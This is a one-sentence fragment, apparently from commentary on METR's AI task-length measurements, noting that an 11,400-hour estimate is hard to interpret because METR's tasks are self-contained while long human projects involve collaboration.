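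Even a precise estimate of 11,400 hours would be hard to interpret, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human projects involve working with other people.
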